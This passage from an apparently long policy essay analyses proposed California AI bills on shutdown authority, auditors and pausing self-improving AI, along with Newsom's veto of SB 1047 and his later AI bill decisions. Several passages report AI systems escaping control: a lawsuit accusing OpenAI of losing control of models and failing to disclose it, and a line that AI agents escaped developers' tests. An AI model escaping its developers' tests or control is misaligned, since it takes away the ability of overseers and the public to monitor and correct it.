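Newsom will leave any law based on the recommendations to Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor in January 2027. Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, verification, incident reports and "real shutdown authority". AVERI had urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers at once.

When the legislative session opened on 7 December, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described it as a bill for AI "speed limits". According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), developers of frontier models would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power. If progress became fast enough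 to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the Office of Emergency Services could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, reserve a share of a company's computing power for reducing risks, or delay a company's internal use of a new model. Officials would first have to make certain findings, and could work with companies on alternatives.

The bill would use compute differently from SB 1047. Its monthly reports might show how much of a company's computing goes to automated research, which is a better sign of self-improvement than the size of any single model. A company could keep every model below 10^26 FLOP in training and still run thousands of AI agents on research for months. But the bill would cover only frontier developers, so lawmakers would need another test to require reports from a company like that.

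Bonta also saw the bill as a response to the problems behind a lawsuit he had filed in November. He accuses OpenAI of losing control of models under development and of failing to disclose this and related incidents in time. No court has tested those claims yet. If he is right, they would show a weakness in disclosure rules that stricter wording alone might not fix, because a state that relies on a company's reports may learn of an escape only when the company chooses to report it.

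McNerney introduced two other bills. One would pause the development of self-improving AI, and the other would require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators established under an earlier law, presumably his own SB 813. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) listed safety standards and emergency shutdown plans among the aims of that day's package.

*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that another proposal, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. State officials could also halt training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). This power would go beyond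 switching off a finished model, and it would make a test that companies can apply before training more useful, since an official who may stop a training run needs to know which runs to watch.

If one of these bills passes in 2027, it would normally take effect in 2028. An urgency clause would bring it into force sooner but, as Moses noted, requires a two-thirds vote.

### Objections and replies

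The governor's office collected only praise for the recommendations, much of it from people who campaign for outside audits, so the case against them has to come mainly from earlier disputes. In 2025, industry groups complained that SB 53 gave power to an official without technical expertise. That complaint is stronger against an emergency office that could halt research. Many founders and investors would also prefer no state standards. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found them "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach during Tech Week in San Francisco.

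Becerra replies that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". This is a persuasive argument for outside verification, because a developer that profits from a release has a motive to judge its own tests leniently, but it doesn't show that the state can write good standards. The November plan partly addresses the concern about expertise by leaving much of the testing to independent organizations, though officials would still have to set the minimum standards and decide which organizations to trust. The industry is also divided. Several of its leaders had supported a slowdown in September, and Moses thought a well-written law could very likely win the leading developers' support.

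The independence of those organizations is unsettled too. Bullock pointed out that the agency left the Legislature to decide who selects and pays them, and called the omission encouraging. But the plan could fail over that decision. If each developer chooses its own evaluator, an evaluator that finds too many faults may lose the next contract. The state could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers, but it would then need to know enough to pick competent ones.

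Evaluators can also disagree about a model's score, as the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in 2025. Under SB 53 such a disagreement is mostly debated in public, but under a state standard it could decide whether a company may release its product. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" applies better to a state standard than to SB 1047's size test, because a certificate from an approved evaluator reassures people.

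Emergency powers raise a different concern about civil liberties. Millions of people use these models to write, study and find information, and an official who can shut one down at once could do so by mistake or for political reasons. Lawmakers could limit the danger with a narrow definition of an emergency, a short time limit and quick review by a court. However, each limit may allow a company or a model to do more damage during legal disputes. Becker's requirement of official findings is a start, but the protection it offers depends on how specific those findings must be.

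The federal government may fight California over these measures. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and Moses expects binding requirements to meet resistance from a Justice Department task force that targets state AI laws. OpenAI's old argument for national rules has some force, because a pause that applies only in California might move research elsewhere. But if the state waits for Congress, it may have no binding standards.

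## Whether the veto called for broader coverage of harms

Newsom's decisions on bills between his veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and his last regular signing deadline on 30 September 2026 help to explain what he wanted in 2024. His veto letter complained that the bill ignored critical decisions and sensitive data. This could be a request for laws against more kinds of harm, such as unfair hiring and the misuse of personal information, but the letter also fits two other aims, which would lead to quite different laws.

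### Three readings of the veto

One reading of the veto is that Newsom thought SB 1047 focused too much on rare catastrophes and wanted the law to protect people from everyday harms as well. His wording supports this reading. Four months earlier, Colorado's governor had signed a law that defined a high-risk system by its part in consequential decisions, and Newsom's phrases "high-risk environments" and "critical decision-making" resemble that law's language. Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz both feared that Newsom would go on to regulate AI by use. Ball thought this had already begun, because an executive order from Newsom had led the state to require would-be contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

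On the better-targeting reading, Newsom shared the bill's concern with catastrophe and wanted a law that addressed the same harms but applied to dangerous models of any size. The developer of a small model that could help someone design a pathogen would have duties under such a law, while the developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities would have few or none.

On the lighter-rules reading, Newsom mainly wanted less regulation, and the point about size gave him a respectable reason to reject the bill. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that he would be "rather shocked" to learn that Newsom really found SB 1047 "insufficiently comprehensive". He thought three other explanations were more likely: Newsom worried about the effect on industry and innovation, companies lobbied successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president. Only the last two are unflattering,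 because a governor worried about industry and innovation could honestly believe that the bill would do more harm than good, even if he explained his reasons poorly.

Each reading predicts how Newsom would treat later bills.

| Newsom's main aim | A bill on automated decisions about people | A bill on dangerous small models | A light law for the largest developers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader harms | Sign | No clear prediction | Sign only as one law among several |
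| Better targeting | No clear prediction | Sign | Object to its scope |
| Lighter rules | Veto, or sign once it is weak | Veto | Sign |

### Evidence in the letter

Newsom began his letter by praising other bills, writing that the Legislature had sent him "several thoughtful proposals" on threats to democracy, deepfakes and misinformation, online privacy, critical infrastructure and disruptions in the workforce. Most of these are everyday harms, so he evidently thought the law should deal with them, or wanted people to think so. But he presented them as problems that other bills were already addressing, and did not complain that SB 1047 had left them out.

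In discussing SB 1047, Newsom wrote mostly about catastrophe. He noted that ways of "addressing the risk of catastrophic harm are rapidly evolving", defended California's role in national security, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a disaster. On the same day, he ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of potential catastrophic events. These points and his warning about small, specialized models fit the reading that he wanted better targeting of catastrophic risks rather than coverage of more kinds of harm. His phrase about sensitive data doesn't fit that reading, because a model can help build a weapon without processing anyone's personal information.

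Newsom wrote that SB 1047 was not the best way to protect the public from "real threats posed by the technology", which can be read in two ways. He may have meant threats that are already happening, in which case he was dismissing catastrophic risk as speculation, much as Zoe Lofgren had. Or he may have meant that the state should look at the danger itself instead of the size of the model, in which case he was asking for a better test of catastrophic risk. The second reading fits better with the next paragraph of his veto message, where he insists on acting before a catastrophe.

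If Newsom had wanted only to spare the industry, he wouldn't have needed to promise enforceable penalties in his veto letter or concede that California might have to act alone. Supporters of the lighter-rules reading can still point to the letter's opening boast that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and to its closing warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

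### Newsom's remarks and the lobbying before the veto

Newsom avoided taking a position when asked about Wiener's bill in May 2024. He said lawmakers had to balance the calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED. He was more critical in September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. He said California must lead in regulating AI because the federal government had not acted, but that SB 1047 "can have a chilling effect on the industry", the Associated Press reported.

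This remark is the best evidence from before the veto that Newsom cared more about the burden on companies than about gaps in the bill. A bill that also covered small models would have chilled more of the industry. Kelsey Piper predicted that "if there were a more comprehensive bill he'd veto that one too". Michael Cohen argued that if Newsom had really wanted the bill to go further, he could easily have told Wiener's office.

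A few days before the veto, Newsom told reporters that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he described it as a rare kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is. This frank description of lobbying suggests that he was still undecided, or wanted to appear so, but it doesn't show which argument persuaded him.

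Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the Legislature, the governor's office and state agencies in the first half of 2024. That sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so only a small part of it may have gone toward this bill. It also leaves out July to September, when lobbying the governor probably mattered most.

The bill also had influential supporters, with Elon Musk and Anthropic cautiously backing it. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety." Newsom would therefore have disappointed powerful people whether he signed the bill or vetoed it. The opponents' success is consistent with the reading that he wanted lighter rules, but they might also have persuaded him that the size test was a mistake.

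### The AI bills of 2024

Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, according to Linklaters, and wrote in his letter that they regulated "specific, known risks". They covered deepfakes, misinformation, watermarks on AI-generated content, and protections for children and workers. Some restricted election deepfakes, and others stopped studios from using AI to imitate Hollywood performers without permission. SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, requires companies to give the public free tools for detecting AI-generated content. SB 896 requires government agencies to assess the risks of using generative AI and disclose when they use it.

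These signatures support a modest version of the broader-harms reading, in which Newsom wanted the law to address everyday harms but preferred a separate bill for each. He might therefore have seen no need to add such harms to SB 1047. Linklaters, commenting on the veto, thought the pressure on both developers and deployers of AI remained high. Deployers are the employers, lenders and other organizations that use AI, and SB 1047 would hardly have affected them.

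Mowshowitz called the other bills "far less impactful" than SB 1047. He was right if the bills are judged by how well they protect against catastrophe. A law against deceptive election videos is also easier to sign than one that changes how thousands of employers choose staff, because few companies want to defend such videos.

Newsom did not face that harder choice in 2024. AB 2930, the bill against discrimination by automated tools, and a bill to make developers label AI-generated content had both died in the Senate a month before the veto. The Associated Press reported that both had met growing opposition from the technology industry and others.

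### Two vetoes in 2025

A bill on automated decisions first reached Newsom in 2025. SB 7, known to its supporters as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. It would also have barred them from using such software to infer a worker's religion or punish union activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill and later wrote the state's law on voluntary AI verification. SB 7 applied based on what employers used a system for, regardless of model size, and it covered decisions that can deprive people of their livelihoods. If Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it ignored critical decisions, SB 7 should have appealed to him.

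Newsom vetoed McNerney's bill on 13 October 2025. In his explanation, quoted by HR Dive, he said he shared McNerney's concern but that the bill would burden businesses with "unfocused notification requirements" even if they used only "the most innocuous tools". He also objected that its "overly broad restrictions" might deprive employers of "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees", and that it did not directly address misuse. According to the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, the state's privacy agency was about to introduce its own rules on automated decisions, and Newsom wanted to "assess the efficacy of these regulations" before signing more legislation.

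Newsom's 2025 complaint about burdening the "most innocuous tools" closely resembles his 2024 complaint about the "most basic functions," even though SB 7 selected systems by use and SB 1047 selected them by size. This suggests that he objected in both cases to the burden on harmless activity, and that changing the selection test alone would not have satisfied him. His objection to SB 7 supports the reading that he wanted lighter rules, but it doesn't rule out the other readings, because a person can want the law to prevent unfair dismissals and still think employers shouldn't have to send out notices about a scheduling program.

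The same month, he vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on children's chatbots, also because he considered it too broad. He feared that its restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots altogether, and promised to develop a new bill on the subject in 2026, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Critics had also objected that the bill would make companies and regulators decide which of a chatbot's answers were factually correct.

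Wong (2025) reported in *State Yields on AI Laws* that activists instead believed politicians had weakened or dropped safeguards because technology companies threatened to leave California. Two weeks before these vetoes, Newsom had signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's compute threshold and addressed a mostly narrower set of harms. It differed from SB 1047 most obviously in requiring much less of developers. If Newsom had rejected SB 1047 chiefly because it missed small models or ignored how people use AI, he had nearly as much reason to reject SB 53.

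### The failure of AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 came much closer to Colorado's approach than SB 7 did. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported AB 1018, described it as similar to Colorado's approach. The bill covered decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance and government benefits. It applied to state and local agencies as well as companies, so it would have covered the benefits office that takes advice from a large model, which California's privacy regulations do not cover.

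The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025. That September, Bauer-Kahan held it back until the next year for "productive conversations with the Governor's office", according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Newsom's staff may have wanted to improve the bill or to weaken it. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed stopping the bill partly to the industry's objections.

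AB 1018 returned on 21 August 2026 in a much narrower form. According to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), an earlier version would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and assess their impact. The 28 August text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* would mainly have required developers to supply instructions. Organizations using a system would have had to tell people about it, explain its role in a bad outcome and let them appeal.

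Even this version got no further than the Senate floor. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists it as ready for a final debate and vote on 30 August, the day before the two-year session ended, but shows no vote. Newsom therefore never had to sign or veto it. California still has no general law like Colorado's on consequential decisions, which weakens the claim that the veto of SB 1047 began a campaign for one. But the Legislature failed to pass such a bill in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so Newsom is not solely responsible.

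### The signings of 2026

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work. The most important was SB 947, McNerney's second attempt at the No Robo Bosses Act. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to Tobey and colleagues, no other state has such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

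Suppose a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver for slow routes. The company could not fire him on that recommendation alone. A manager would first have to check it against, for example, the traffic records for those days. When the company announced the decision, it would have to tell the driver about the software and, if he asked, describe the data used. The ban doesn't apply to hiring, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a résumé-screening program.

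The other three laws are narrower. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), SB 951 requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when AI or other automation caused the layoffs entirely or in substantial part. AB 1883 restricts surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

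Newsom gave the same public reason for all four. "AI should expand opportunity — not come at the expense of workers and families," he said in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). He added that the state was "putting people at the center" as AI changed the workplace. This language fits the broader-harms reading but is too general to explain why he signed SB 947 after vetoing SB 7.

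One possible explanation is that McNerney fixed what Newsom had disliked. SB 947 ties its notice to a particular decision about a particular worker, so an employer with a harmless scheduling program would have less paperwork. Still, the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom had accepted much the same objection a year earlier. He also did not wait to see how the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions worked, since businesses do not have to comply with them until January 2027.

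Another explanation is political. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Seven became law. He vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers, but signed a separate measure that lets doctors use their own judgment when AI tools advise on patients' care.

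Newsom's political ambitions could explain any of these decisions, whether he signed or vetoed, so they do little to show what he believed about AI. Mowshowitz suggested that presidential ambition might have led Newsom to veto SB 1047 when the technology industry was pressing for a veto. The same ambition could have led him to sign SB 947 when the unions were pressing for a signature.

Other laws from that September do not fit well with the reading that Newsom wanted lighter rules. SB 1119, on companion chatbots for minors, requires independent child safety audits. It also lets harmed children and their parents sue, a right that WilmerHale found in none of the other new AI and privacy laws it reviewed. The law largely fulfilled the promise Newsom made when he vetoed the earlier chatbot bill. He had also just asked state agencies to recommend shutdown requirements and outside evaluators for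 AI companies. When he signed the worker laws, he told reporters that "we have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" and left open the possibility of a special session, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

AB 1864, which Newsom signed along with the worker laws, lends some unexpected support to the better-targeting reading. It requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers and check what they are sending out. The governor's office described the aim as keeping "powerful biological tools out of the wrong hands". If someone used a biology model of any size to design a pathogen, the law might stop them when they ordered the DNA. The law places no duty on model developers, but it addresses the danger that best fits Newsom's warning about specialized models. A bill that placed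 duties on developers of dangerous small models would have been a more direct test of what he wanted, but the Legislature never sent him one.

### What the record can show about his aims

Newsom was willing to regulate everyday harms. He signed laws against them in 2024 and 2026, and when he vetoed SB 7 he wrote that he shared the concern behind it. He also signed SB 53, which uses a size test, so he did not object to such tests in themselves. His most consistent complaint was that a bill burdened harmless activity too much. The most plausible account is that he wanted separate, fairly narrow laws for separate problems, worried a good deal about the cost to business, and became more willing to accept that cost by 2026. His objection to regulating by model size was probably sincere but not decisive.

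The record does not show why Newsom changed his position. Between the two versions of the No Robo Bosses Act, McNerney revised the bill, the unions increased their pressure, and AI agents escaped from their developers' tests. Any of these might have been enough. The private calls Newsom joked about in 2024 might explain the veto better than his letter does, but there is no public account of them.

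A governor decides only on the bills that reach him. Legislators may weaken or abandon a bill because they expect a veto, and his staff can privately ask for changes. His signatures and vetoes may therefore make him look more willing to regulate than he is. The talks over AB 1018 could be an example of this, or an honest attempt to rescue a difficult bill.

### What the argument implies at its word

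Whatever Newsom's motives, his complaint about small models, if correct, means that the law should cover more models, but not that it should cover more kinds of harm, because he compared the danger of small models with that of the models SB 1047 already targeted.

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI is less clearly a call for broader coverage. Legislators could have fully satisfied it by exempting any large model whose developer showed that people used it only for low-risk tasks. The bill would then have taken account of environments, decisions and data, and would no longer have applied strict standards to basic functions. Yet it would have covered fewer systems and no new harms.

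Adding rules on hiring, loans and public benefits to the bill would have covered more harms, but Newsom's complaint about basic functions would still have applied.

Newsom's argument calls for broader coverage of harms only if one also assumes that the law should impose duties wherever an AI system poses a serious risk, and that wrongly losing a job or a disability benefit is such a risk. Both assumptions are reasonable, and Newsom's phrase "the system's actual risks" is not limited to catastrophes. But they only support having rules on everyday harms somewhere in state law. They would count against SB 1047 only if one bill had to deal with every serious risk from AI, and Newsom can hardly have believed that, since he had just signed 17 other AI bills.
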